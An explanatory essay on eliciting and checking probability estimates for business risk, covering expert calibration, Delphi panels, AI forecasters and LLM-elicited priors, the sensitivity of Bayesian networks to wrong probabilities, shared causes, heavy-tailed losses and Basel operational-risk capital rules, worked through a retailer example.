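There are good objections to that comparison. Cooke invented the method, and the 32 out of 33 result favours it because the combination was scored on the same test questions that set the weights. A fairer check sets the weights with some of the questions and scores the result on the rest. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several attempts at this. The 33 studies had about 11 test questions each, so splitting them leaves five or six to judge an expert by. An early critique covered too few studies to settle the matter, and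 later split-sample tests on larger sets of studies have favoured the weights. None of these tests shows how well the experts did on the real questions, because the answers to those usually never become known.

Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, but a small firm can still use the part that takes the least work. Before an FMEA meeting, the retailer could ask each person for ranges on ten figures from its own records, such as last March's returns or the longest outage of the year, and then show them their scores. Someone whose ranges miss six of the ten figures will probably give a wider range next time.

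#### Private estimate, discussion, revision

The Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, structures how a group makes estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. Experts read the same briefing, then privately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the figures and the arguments for the highest and lowest. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the figures settle. Writing the first estimate privately keeps experts from anchoring on each other's figures, and the anonymous summary lets them judge an argument without knowing its author's seniority.

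A full study with three rounds takes three to four months. The retailer could do a rough version in an hour. Five people would each write a figure on a card, those with the highest and lowest figures would explain their reasoning, and then everyone would write a second figure.

The evidence on accuracy is less clear. In a ransomware study that Lorenz and Fritz re-examined, the spread of the human experts' estimates fell by about a quarter after feedback, which shows that they agreed more but not that they were more accurate. In another study, two panels of cybersecurity experts each gave two rounds of estimates of the chance of successful malware development with AI help. The panels' answers to the same questions differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, a disagreement that a firm convening only one panel would not see.

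### Probabilities from AI

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935), compared with 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result against people with outstanding forecasting records in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), but it last collected those people's forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate.

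Public questions often come with news coverage and sometimes with a market price, but a firm's own questions usually have neither. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been given, and that none clearly beat it. There is no market price for whether the retailer's payment provider will fail. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists finding information among the skills that forecasting tests, but the facts that matter most for the warehouse, such as the state of its wiring, aren't online.

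Forecasting contests are also a weak test of how well people estimate the chances of rare events. If the true chance of a fire is 0.5%, a forecaster who says 5% has a Brier score only 0.002 worse, on average, than one who says 0.5%. Saying that a fair coin has a 54.5% chance of landing heads carries the same penalty. For the retailer, estimating 5% instead of 0.5% raises the calculated expected loss from €30,000 to €300,000.

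Firms can also ask a language model to fill in a network's probability tables. In the test on eighty published networks, Nafar and colleagues found that a model's estimates combined with three observations came closer to the published tables than 30 observations alone. The models did better when asked about each state of a node separately than when asked for a whole row at once. The models did badly on a network that predicts industrial dust explosions, the kind of rare, specialised risk where a firm most needs help.

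*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) objects more broadly that in many such tests, researchers set the "true" answer close to what an expert or the model would propose, so the model's estimate was bound to look good.

Lorenz and Fritz had better benchmarks for some of their tests. They ran Delphi panels of five simulated experts, each with a different professional background. One task was to estimate how often AI agents succeed at security tasks, given other agents' results as evidence. The two strongest models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while simply using the other agents' average would have been off by 12 to 20 points. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one human panel, closer than the second human panel did.

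Five simulated experts are not equivalent to five people, however. In the first round, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per question, and the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also found less spread among simulated experts than among human ones, although the models' estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. They thought the models might be underestimating total risk. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly found that five models rated the risk of 18 cybersecurity scenarios lower than senior and specialist staff did. The true risks were unknown, so the staff may instead have been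 too cautious.

The models' stated ranges are the weakest part of their estimates. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and pay, and the models' 95% ranges contained the true figure only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning time didn't consistently help. The simulated panels did somewhat better, at 39% to 80%. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models, like people, are most overconfident on hard questions.

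*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes calibration against known outcomes as an unsolved problem and advises putting simulated experts through the same structured process as human ones. Hobor and colleagues tested a simple correction called conformal prediction. For questions with known answers, they divided each error by the width of the stated range. They found the multiplier that would have covered 95% of those errors and widened new ranges by it. With this correction, most models' ranges contained the true answer close to 95% of the time.

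The same correction works for a manager's ranges, but a 95% range needs at least 19 past estimates with known outcomes, and the new question has to resemble the old ones. The retailer could collect that many for delivery times or returns within a year or two, but it has none for fires.

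## How much do wrong probabilities change a Bayesian network's answer?

Most networks contain guessed probabilities, and people's guesses are often further off than they believe. These errors matter only to the extent that they change the network's answer. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this by deliberately adding errors to a working network's probability tables and measuring how much worse it performs.

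### Measuring the damage to an entry

To simulate wrong probabilities, researchers change the odds of each entry in a network's tables, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. They take the base-10 logarithm of the odds, add a random amount from a bell curve, and convert the result back into a probability. This keeps every entry between 0 and 1, whereas subtracting ten percentage points, a modest change to 50%, would take 5% below zero. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of the bell curve. At a σ of 0.2, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, and about a third of the entries change by more than that.

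| Noise level σ | Typical error in the odds | An entry of 5% becomes | An entry of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | factor of 1.6 | 3.2% or 7.7% | 39% or 61% |
| 0.48 | factor of 3 | 1.7% or 14% | 25% or 75% |
| 1 | factor of 10 | 0.5% or 34% | 9% or 91% |
| 3 | factor of 1,000 | 0.005% or 98% | 0.1% or 99.9% |

The retailer's team was 90% sure that each guess about data theft was within a factor of 3, which implies a σ of about 0.29. If the team is as overconfident as the finance executives, and the factor is nearer 20, σ is about 0.8.

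### From reassurance to doubt

*The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) reports the first large experiment, which added noise to the probabilities in networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. Even large amounts of noise made diagnosis only modestly worse. A companion paper, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996), used three networks with 42, 146 and 245 nodes, cut from a larger medical one. A computer generated the patients from the larger network, so the researchers knew which diseases each patient had. They scored each network by the average probability it gave to the true state of each disease, present or absent. With every finding entered and no noise, the score was 0.978.

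The researchers then added noise with a σ of 1, 2 or 3 to one kind of entry at a time. Errors in the chance that a disease produces a symptom did more harm than errors in how common a disease is or in how often a symptom appears without any listed disease. Henrion and colleagues concluded that getting the right diseases, findings and links into a network matters more than precise numbers.

This is partly because averages hide errors. Suppose 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. One program gives each of them a probability of 70%. Another gives 100% to half of them and 40% to the rest, at random. Both programs give the correct answer an average probability of 0.58, so that score doesn't reflect errors that matter to individual patients. The Brier score, which penalises large errors more heavily, is 0.21 for the first program and 0.30 for the second, where lower is better.

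The other reason is that the noise-free answers were often already close to 0 or 1, where errors in the odds change the probability very little.

Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, built three networks for diagnosing faults in airplane systems and found some of them more sensitive than earlier work had suggested. They objected to the average probability as a measure and proposed comparing the ranking of the most probable causes. They also doubted results at very high noise, where normally distributed errors in the log-odds push most probabilities towards 0 or 1. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that this happens from a σ of about 1, the lowest level in their experiment. Probabilities distorted that much no longer resemble the rough estimates a person would give.

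Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, re-examined the question using eight medical models and data from real patients. The largest model, Hepar II, has 70 variables, covers 11 liver diseases and comes with 699 patient records. When they repeated the 1996 measurement on Hepar II, the average probability of the true disease rose with noise, probably because random errors tend to raise the probability of rare diseases. For individual patients, however, noise changed the order of the most likely diseases.

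They therefore counted how often a model's most likely diagnosis was correct. Accuracy fell in all eight models as noise grew. It fell least when the errors imitated overconfident experts, who push small probabilities lower and large ones higher, and most when they imitated underconfident experts, who pull all probabilities towards the middle. Accuracy hardly fell when σ was below about 0.2. That threshold is approximate because the 2024 tests raised the noise in steps of 0.5. The finer evidence comes from an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, which tested Hepar II in steps of 0.1.

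Accuracy can also make a model look more robust than it is, because always guessing the most common outcome can be right most of the time. In *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure on the Accuracy*, Oniśko and Druzdzel removed every arrow from six of these models, and two still diagnosed about 80% of patients correctly. A model without arrows always gives the most common diagnosis, and in one of the two, 78% of patients had that diagnosis. Similarly, if 1% of orders are fraudulent, a fraud detector that never raises an alarm classifies 99% of orders correctly.

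### Rounding is safe, except to zero

The earlier paper also rounded Hepar II's 2,139 entries to coarser and coarser steps, much as a team does when it estimates in round numbers. Accuracy collapsed at first. Then Oniśko and Druzdzel replaced every zero that the rounding had created with a very small probability, and most of the loss disappeared:

| Entries rounded to the nearest | Correct diagnoses, zeros left in | Correct diagnoses, zeros replaced |
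|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 10 points | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 20 points | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 50 points | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 100 points | 16.1% | 47.9% |

A zero does so much harm because no evidence can raise it. If the retailer enters 0% for "fraud by an existing customer", the network will still give 0% after a dozen stolen-card reports from that customer. It made little difference whether the zero was replaced with 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone filling in tables quickly, because they can enter a rough small number where their first thought is "never".

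### One wrong entry in a fraud alarm

A team can't tell from average accuracy which of its own guesses to worry about. A two-node network shows why some matter far more than others. Suppose the retailer's software flags suspicious orders. One order in a hundred is fraudulent, and the software flags 90% of the fraudulent orders and 5% of the honest ones.

Out of 100,000 orders, 1,000 are fraudulent and the software flags 900 of them. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest orders. The probability that a flagged order is fraudulent is therefore 900 / 5,850, or 15%. Changing one entry at a time gives:

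| Entry | Original figure | Changed to | Probability of fraud after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 48% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% | 14% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 99% | 17% |
| Share of orders that are fraudulent | 1% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Share of orders that are fraudulent | 1% | 2% | 27% |

The false-alarm rate matters so much because it applies to the 99,000 legitimate orders, while the hit rate applies only to the 1,000 fraudulent ones. Each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate produces 990 more false alarms, almost as many as there are frauds.

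The same pattern holds in networks of any size. A network's answer is the probability of the event together with the findings, divided by the probability of the findings. Both are sums of products like the rows in the port example, and any one entry appears at most once in each product. So if x is a single entry and everything else stays fixed, the top and the bottom are both straight-line functions of x, and

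answer = (a × x + b) / (c × x + d)

A sensitivity function gives the network's answer as a function of one of its probabilities. For the false-alarm rate x, it is 0.009 / (0.99x + 0.009), which drops steeply while x is small and then flattens out. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, note that at most three numbers determine the curve, so an analyst can find it by running the network with only three values of the probability.

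They applied it to a network for judging how far cancer of the oesophagus has spread, which two specialists helped to build. It has 42 variables and 932 entries. The network was quite sensitive, which contradicted the 1996 findings. For one patient, lowering one entry from 5% to 4.8% changed the most likely stage of the cancer, and perhaps the treatment. But the slopes they report imply that the two leading stages were less than one percentage point apart, so a doctor who saw both probabilities would have known that the stages were almost equally likely.

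"Admissible deviation" is Van der Gaag and Renooij's term for how far an entry can move before the most likely answer changes. In the fraud example, the most likely answer after an alarm is "honest order". That changes if the false-alarm rate falls below 0.9% or the share of fraudulent orders rises above 5.3%. Changing the hit rate alone cannot change it.

### A limit on the damage

Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, proved a limit that holds for every network, whatever its arrows. If one entry of a yes/no node changes, the odds of any answer change by at most the same factor as the odds of that entry. Suppose an entry's odds are wrong by a factor of 3:

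| Answer before correcting the entry | Lowest it can become | Highest it can become |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 15% | 6% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 99% | 97% | 99.7% |

Wrong probabilities can move an answer in the middle of the range by many percentage points, but they barely move one near 0 or 1, which helps to explain why the 1996 networks seemed so robust.

The limit also explains why a two-point error matters more when the probability is small. Going from 1% to 3% triples the odds, while going from 50% to 52% hardly changes them. Chan and Darwiche give the example of a network about a building's fire alarm. When someone reports that people are leaving but there is no smoke, the network gives a 50% chance that somebody tampered with the alarm. An expert who thinks it should be at least 65% can get there by raising the initial chance of tampering from 2% to 3.6%, or by lowering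 the chance of a false report from 1% to 0.47%. Few people could say from memory which figure in each pair is right.

The bound covers an error in one entry, but errors in several entries can multiply. If the odds for all three entries in the fraud example are wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors all push the answer the same way, the answer could be as low as 2% or as high as 63%.

### Do the reassuring results carry over to a business forecast?

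The noise experiments all tested diagnosis, in which a network is given findings about a patient or an airplane and identifies the most likely cause. A business often needs a prediction instead, such as the chance of a fire next year. Henrion and colleagues warned that predictive uses might be more sensitive to wrong probabilities than diagnosis. None of the experiments measured this, so what follows is an inference from the arithmetic.

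For rare events, counting correct diagnoses is as weak a test as a forecasting contest. If a manager puts the retailer's chance of a fire at 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 200, "no fire" is still the most likely outcome, but the expected loss falls from €30,000 to €10,000. Overconfident errors like this one did the least harm in Oniśko and Druzdzel's tests, but they may be the most dangerous kind for a firm deciding how much insurance to buy.

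Findings can also make up for a wrong starting probability, but a forecast may have no findings to use. Suppose three independent fraud checks, each as accurate as the retailer's software, all flag the same order. The probability of fraud is then 98%. If the true share of fraudulent orders is 0.33% instead of 1%, the probability is still 95%, and if the share is 3%, it is 99%. Before any checks, the retailer's expected fraud losses vary ninefold over the same range of shares.

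Findings don't correct wrong estimates of how often those findings occur, however. If each of the three checks flags 15% of honest orders instead of 5%, the true probability of fraud is 69%. Fraud is still the most likely explanation, but a retailer that cancels every order the network puts above 95% would cancel many honest ones. The checks may also share a cause of error, which the network leaves out if it has no arrow for it.

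A wrong probability can distort a diagnosis more than a forecast. A forecast made without any findings has a sensitivity function that is a straight line no steeper than 1, so an entry that is wrong by ten points moves the forecast by at most ten points. In the port example, the forecast chance that supplier A is late is 14%. If the chance of a delay when the port is closed is 70% instead of 90%, the forecast falls only to 13%, because the port seldom closes. If the chance of a delay when the port is open is 20% instead of 10%, the forecast rises to 23.5%.

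For frequent events, a rough network can give a usable forecast if the probabilities that apply most of the time were estimated carefully. For rare events, an error of a few percentage points or less can greatly change the expected loss. If sprinklers fail to contain three fires in ten instead of one in ten, the yearly chance of losing the warehouse rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the expected loss triples to €90,000.

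The limited evidence from risk networks supports the same conclusion. *Marine transportation risk assessment using Bayesian Network* uses historical data and expert judgement to estimate the chance that an oil tanker collides, founders or runs aground on the Northern Sea Route. Varying the inputs changed the likelihood of accidents significantly. This is only one network, and others may be more or less sensitive.

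Some published sensitivity analyses rank causes instead of testing the effect of wrong probabilities. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) looks at why small firms struggle to adopt zero trust, a security approach in which no user or device is trusted by default. The probability that money is a barrier rises from 60% to 74% when the measures go from cheap to expensive, but only from 61.1% to 61.8% when the firm is bad at estimating its budget. This ranking helps a manager choose what to work on, but it doesn't show how the 74% would change if the expert who supplied the probability table had guessed badly.

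### Finding the entries that matter

A team can measure how much each of its guesses affects the answer without using any theory. It picks a plausible low and high value for each entry, runs the network with each value while holding the other entries fixed, and ranks the entries by how far the answer moved. Analysts draw the result as a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest on top. In the fraud example, the bars for the false-alarm rate and the share of fraudulent orders would be long, and the bar for the hit rate would be short.

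The range for each probability should reflect how well the team knows it. If the team varies every entry by 10% of its value, it treats a well-established hit rate the same as a guessed fraud rate.

The team also has to run the test with the findings it expects to enter, because these change which entries matter. In the oesophagus network, 206 of the 932 entries affected the stage of the cancer before any findings were entered. With patients' test results entered, the number varied by patient and reached 826. Similarly, the retailer's hit rate hardly affects the chance of fraud among flagged orders, but among the orders that the software lets through, that chance is 0.21% if the hit rate is 80% and 0.01% if it is 99%. Out of 1,000 frauds, the software would miss 200 in the first case and 10 in the second.

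Changing one entry at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. In *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues recommend also varying all the entries at once with random draws, as the web calculator does for a chain of guesses. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the result is overall but not which entry causes the uncertainty, so the two tests work best together. In a small made-up network about brain tumours, the answers spread further upwards than downwards, which suggests the true probability could be well above the single figure.

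Software can also estimate the gain from better data. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) describes a method for calculating how uncertainty in a network's probabilities affects the uncertainty of its answer, and tests it on 70 published yes/no networks with 3 to 122 variables. The method can estimate how much the variance of the answer would fall if more observations cut the variance of one probability to a tenth of its current value.

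### Networks that accept ranges

A team that can't defend a single figure for a probability can enter a range instead. The result is a credal network, which represents every ordinary network that has the same arrows and probabilities within the ranges. Its answer is also a range, from the lowest to the highest probability that any of those networks would give.

Suppose the retailer thinks that between 0.5% and 2% of orders are fraudulent, that the software flags 80% to 99% of them, and that it flags 2.5% to 10% of honest orders. The sensitivity function for each of these probabilities either only rises or only falls, so the extreme answers lie at the ends of the ranges. The probability of fraud after an alarm is lowest, about 4%, with the fewest frauds, the lowest hit rate and the most false alarms. It is highest, about 45%, with the opposite values.

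That is an honest answer, but a wide one. Tolo, Patelli and Beer (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for bayesian networks with interval probabilities*, warn that such ranges can be too wide to support a decision, and they developed methods to find which inputs to improve at the lowest cost. The retailer can do this by hand, replacing one range at a time with an exact figure:

| What the retailer measures exactly | Probability of fraud after an alarm |
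|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% to 45% |
| Hit rate (90%) | 4% to 42% |
| Share of orders that are fraudulent (1%) | 7% to 29% |
| False-alarm rate (5%) | 7% to 29% |

Months spent measuring the hit rate would narrow the range by only about three points.

The full range allows for every error going in the worst direction at once. If the retailer instead treats its ranges as 90% ranges with independent errors, the answer lies between roughly 6% and 33% nine times out of ten. The full range is safer when one person supplied all the guesses and may have leaned the same way on each.

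Trying every combination of low and high ends is easy with three entries, which have eight combinations, but twenty entries have more than a million. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, reviews faster methods but finds that credal networks still need much more computing than ordinary ones. The review lists only 20 applications of credal networks and a related method, including landslides, nuclear plants and shipping accidents. Free tools exist, and pyAgrum's *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian networks using credal networks* shows how to turn an ordinary network into a credal one by stating how much noise to allow on each entry.

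Zhang, Thai and colleagues used ranges in *Addressing the epistemic uncertainty in maritime accidents modelling using Bayesian network* because experts' exact figures about accidents are highly uncertain. But the experts supply the ranges too, and people's ranges tend to be too narrow. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, outside the retailer's range of 2.5% to 10%, the highest possible answer is 67% rather than 45%. The retailer could check the answer fairly easily by recording how many flagged orders turn out to be fraudulent, which measures it directly without any of the three guesses.

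## What happens when the model leaves out a shared cause or a rare large loss?

Measuring a false-alarm rate more carefully improves one number in a network, but it can't add a missing arrow. Better estimates also don't help a team that uses one typical cost for a risk whose cost varies enormously. In both cases, the total can be badly wrong even if every figure in the worksheet is right.

### Two safeguards on one power supply

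An FMEA row covers one failure at a time. Suppose the retailer wants to add a second fire safeguard, a gas system that smothers flames between the racks. The sprinklers fail to contain one fire in ten, and the gas system would fail at the same rate. If the two fail independently, both fail in one fire out of 100, which lowers the yearly chance of losing the warehouse from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000 and the expected loss from €30,000 to €3,000.

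Now suppose that the sprinkler pump and the gas system run on the same power supply, which is down during 5% of fires. Both safeguards fail in those fires. To keep its overall failure rate at one in ten, each safeguard must also fail on its own in 5.3% of the other fires. Both then fail in

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 5.3%

of fires. The chance of losing the warehouse is 1 in 380 and the expected loss is €15,800. The gas system saves €14,200 a year instead of €27,000, so at a price of €20,000 a year it would no longer pay for itself on average. The two safeguards have the same failure rates and the same scores in both versions. The team could spot the problem by sorting the worksheet by cause, provided somebody had written "power cut" in both rows.

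*Assessing risk through Composite FMEA with pairwise matrix and Markov chains* applies a modified FMEA to a maker of precast concrete, because many construction injuries happen when two or more failures coincide. The method adds a correction for interdependence to the risk priority number of failures that score below a threshold such as 200, since those above it already require action. This can draw attention to a failure that would otherwise be neglected, but the retailer couldn't use it to work out what the gas system is worth.

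Correct probabilities for each row don't show which failure to fix, either. Käki and colleagues analysed a company whose two suppliers both buy from a third. In three versions of the example, all three suppliers have a 10% chance of disruption, so an FMEA would give them equal occurrence scores. Making the shared supplier perfectly reliable cuts the company's risk by 3.0 percentage points in one version, the smallest gain available, and by 5.4 points in another, the largest. The versions differ mainly in how often the shared supplier's disruptions spread to the other two.

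The same study combined a real map of the 32 suppliers behind the Honda Accord's centre console with invented probabilities. Each firm has a 1% chance of a disruption of its own and a 50% chance of passing a disruption on to a customer, which puts Honda's risk at 8.0%. If a likely strike raises the chance of disruption at one supplier further up the chain to 50%, Honda's risk rises to 19.1%, and the risk at JFC, which supplies Honda directly, rises from about 3% to 27%. A buyer who rated only direct suppliers on their own records would have no reason to change JFC's score.

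### A bank whose controls vary

A shared cause can also link how often losses happen to how large they are. Neil, Fenton and Tailor (2005), in *Using Bayesian Networks to Model Expected and Unexpected Operational Losses*, built two small models of a bank's operational losses, which come from fraud, mistakes and failed systems. In the simpler model, the number of losses and their size are independent. The bank has about ten losses a year, averaging $40,000 each. The number of losses follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. Their size follows an exponential distribution, in which small losses are common and large ones quickly become rare.

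The other model adds a node called process effectiveness, with arrows to both the number and the size of losses. It has seven levels, from the best controls to the worst. The last column below is the product of the two before it:

| Level | Probability | Losses a year | Average size | Average yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 5% | 0.5 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 2 | 11% | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
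| 3 | 22% | 5 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 43% | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 5 | 11% | 15 | $60,000 | $900,000 |
| 6 | 5% | 25 | $70,000 | $1.75 million |
| 7 (worst) | 3% | 40 | $80,000 | $3.2 million |

Neil and colleagues chose these figures so that the average number and size of losses stayed nearly the same as in the simpler model. But the average yearly loss rose from $371,000 to $514,000. The 99th percentile loss, which the bank exceeds in one year out of 100, rose from $1.9 million to $4.9 million.

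The average rises because the bank has more losses in the years when its losses are larger. Expected losses from separate risks can be added even when the risks are linked, but multiplying the average number of losses by their average size is correct only if number and size are unrelated. The $40,000 is an average over the seven levels, weighted by how likely each level is. If the bank averaged the losses in its records, it would get about $53,500, because weak controls produce more of those losses. Multiplying that figure by 9.7 losses a year gives the correct total of about $520,000. The error comes from asking an expert what a loss costs in a typical year. The bank can avoid it by dividing the total amount lost by the number of losses.

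The argument for adding a node for supervision is strong because poor supervision lets more frauds start and lets each one grow for longer, which raises both the number and the size of losses. Neil and colleagues point out that the frauds at Barings and Allied Irish Bank built up over long periods in which managers could have found them.

### How much of the increase comes from the shared cause?

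The published 99th percentiles are too high. About ten independent losses averaging $40,000 should total more than roughly $880,000 in one year out of 100, less than half the paper's $1.9 million. The gap arises because the software, as Neil and colleagues describe it, draws a number of losses and a single size, then calculates the total as if every loss that year were that size. If the size drawn is $184,000, a year with ten losses costs $1.84 million. In a real year, the other nine losses would mostly be much smaller. Multiplying one size by the year's number of losses gives 99th percentiles of about $2 million and $5 million, close to both published figures.

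Drawing each loss separately gives different results:

| Model | Average yearly loss | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Published: no shared cause | $371,000 | $1.9 million |
| Published: shared cause | $514,000 | $4.9 million |
| Separate losses: no shared cause | $390,000 | $0.9 million |
| Separate losses: only the number depends on controls | $390,000 | $1.8 million |
| Separate losses: number and size depend on controls | $520,000 | $3.5 million |

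The corrected figures are lower, but the shared cause now multiplies the 99th percentile by about four, compared with 2.6 in the paper.

Only part of that comes from the link between number and size. The extra node also makes the number of losses vary more, so the 99th percentile of that number rises from 18 a year to 42, and this alone doubles the 99th percentile of the yearly total. The link with size nearly doubles it again. The wider variation in the number of losses is also a form of dependence, because weak controls make many separate losses more likely in the same year. A bank that linked only the number of its losses to the quality of its controls would capture a good part of the effect.

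The result also depends heavily on the 3% chance of the worst level. If that chance were 1%, with the other two percentage points added to level 4, the 99th percentile would fall from $3.5 million to about $2.7 million. At 5%, it would be about $3.8 million. As with the warehouse fire, ten years of records would hardly be enough to distinguish between chances of 1%, 3% and 5%.

Neil and colleagues note that an expert can read the 3% in two ways, as doubt about how good the controls are now or as the share of years in which they are that bad. The two readings give the same forecast for a single year but different forecasts over several years. Under the first reading, if the controls are bad, the bank loses about $3.2 million every year until somebody improves them.

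Neil and colleagues suggest that managers assess their own processes every month or quarter and enter the result in the network. They expect this to improve control of the risk and reduce the capital that regulators require a bank to hold to absorb losses. That gives managers a reason to rate their own processes generously. If they enter controls as certainly at level 4, the 99th percentile falls from $3.5 million to about $1.1 million. Neil and colleagues report that a large South African bank was already using the approach, but they said it was too early to claim that it was valid, and they compared neither model with actual losses.

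### Why a few years of records miss the largest losses

Even the model with a shared cause leaves out very large losses. If losses average $40,000, the exponential distribution gives a loss above $1 million a chance of about 1 in 72 billion. According to O'Reilly's *Operational Risk*, a textbook chapter, supervisors counted more than 100 operational losses above $100 million each, including fraudulent trading losses of $1 billion at Barings and $1.4 billion at Daiwa.

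Such losses have a heavy tail, which means that the chance of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows, so one event can cost more than all the others together. A common model is the Pareto distribution. Suppose that every loss is at least $10,000, and that the chance of exceeding a larger amount x is

(10,000 / x)^(4/3)

The average is $40,000, as before, but the large losses are very different:

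| Size of loss | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Exceeded by half of losses | $28,000 | $17,000 |
| Exceeded by 1 in 100 | $184,000 | $316,000 |
| Exceeded by 1 in 1,000 | $276,000 | $1.8 million |
| Exceeded by 1 in 10,000 | $368,000 | $10 million |

From day to day, the bank with the heavy tail looks safer because half its losses are below $17,000. If it has ten losses a year, one above $1 million happens about once in 46 years, yet such losses make up 22% of the long-run cost. Nine out of ten five-year records would contain none. The average loss in those records would be about $31,000 instead of $40,000, and nothing in them would show that a $10 million loss is possible. The tenth record would probably overstate the average, because a single $2 million loss among 50 raises it to about $71,000.

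The retailer could make this mistake with its payment outages. It has logged four a year at €5,000 each. If one outage in 200 lasts for days in December and costs €1 million, the true average is about €10,000 per outage and the expected yearly loss is €40,000, twice the figure in the worksheet. Such an outage would happen about once in 50 years, so there is an 82% chance that ten years of logs would not include one. The team needs a separate row for the long outage, with its own frequency and cost, because no single severity score describes both kinds.

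### What regulators did with banks' own models

For years, international rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision let banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses. The Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* required a bank to have its supervisor's approval and a model as strict as one based on the 99.9th percentile of annual losses, the level it would exceed in one year out of 1,000. The bank also needed at least five years of its own loss records, or three when it started using the approach.

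Five years of loss records is far too little data to estimate the worst year in 1,000. A bank with ten losses a year would have 50 on record, but its worst year in 1,000 depends on the worst loss in 10,000. Even large banks have too few. A finance book on O'Reilly's site cites research that large international banks typically have 50 to 80 losses above $1 million a year. That gives them 250 to 400 in five years, but they would need to know the worst loss in 50,000 to 80,000.

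The Committee warned in its rules that estimates based mainly on loss records could be unreliable for a business line with a heavy tail and few observed losses. Banks also had to use other firms' losses, assessments of their own controls, and scenarios in which experts judged how bad a severe loss could plausibly be. The capital figure could therefore rest mostly on judgement where the losses were largest.

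As a cautious allowance for shared causes, the rules required banks to add up the risk figures for their different types of loss, which in effect assumes that the worst years coincide. If fraud and system failures each had a 99.9th percentile of €100 million, the bank needed to cover €200 million. It could use a lower total only if it convinced its supervisor that its correlation estimates were sound, including in periods of stress. A business that doesn't know how its risks are linked could add up its own figures in the same way to get a deliberately pessimistic estimate for a bad year.

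In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed that banks stop using their own models to calculate capital for operational risk. It argued that these models were inherently complex, and that banks modelled their risks in so many ways that the results were hard to compare, which made capital figures vary more and eroded confidence in them.

The Committee did not say that the models had forecast losses badly, and it would have struggled to test whether they had. If 30 banks each estimate the 99.9th percentile of their annual losses for ten years, their losses should exceed the estimates 0.3 times in total, on average. If every estimate is so low that the true chance of exceeding it is 1 in 100 each year, the expected total is three, and there is still a 5% chance that no bank's losses exceed its estimate.

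The replacement is a formula. According to the BIS's *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, the Committee introduced it in December 2017 in place of all the earlier methods. It was due to start in 2022, and the Committee later moved the date to January 2023. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* sets out the steps:

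1. The bank works out its business indicator, a measure of its size based on three years of income and expenses.
2. It takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. This is the baseline.
3. It multiplies its average yearly operational loss over the past ten years by 15.
4. It multiplies the baseline by a factor that depends on the ratio of the third figure to the baseline. The factor is ln(e − 1 + ratio^0.8), which equals 1 when the two are the same.

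A bank with an indicator of €5 billion has a baseline of €720 million. If it loses €30 million a year on average, the ratio is 0.625, the factor is 0.88 and the bank must hold about €630 million. A single €1 billion fraud would raise its average yearly loss to €130 million and its required capital to about €990 million. After ten years the fraud would drop out of the record and the requirement would fall again, whether or not the bank had improved its supervision.

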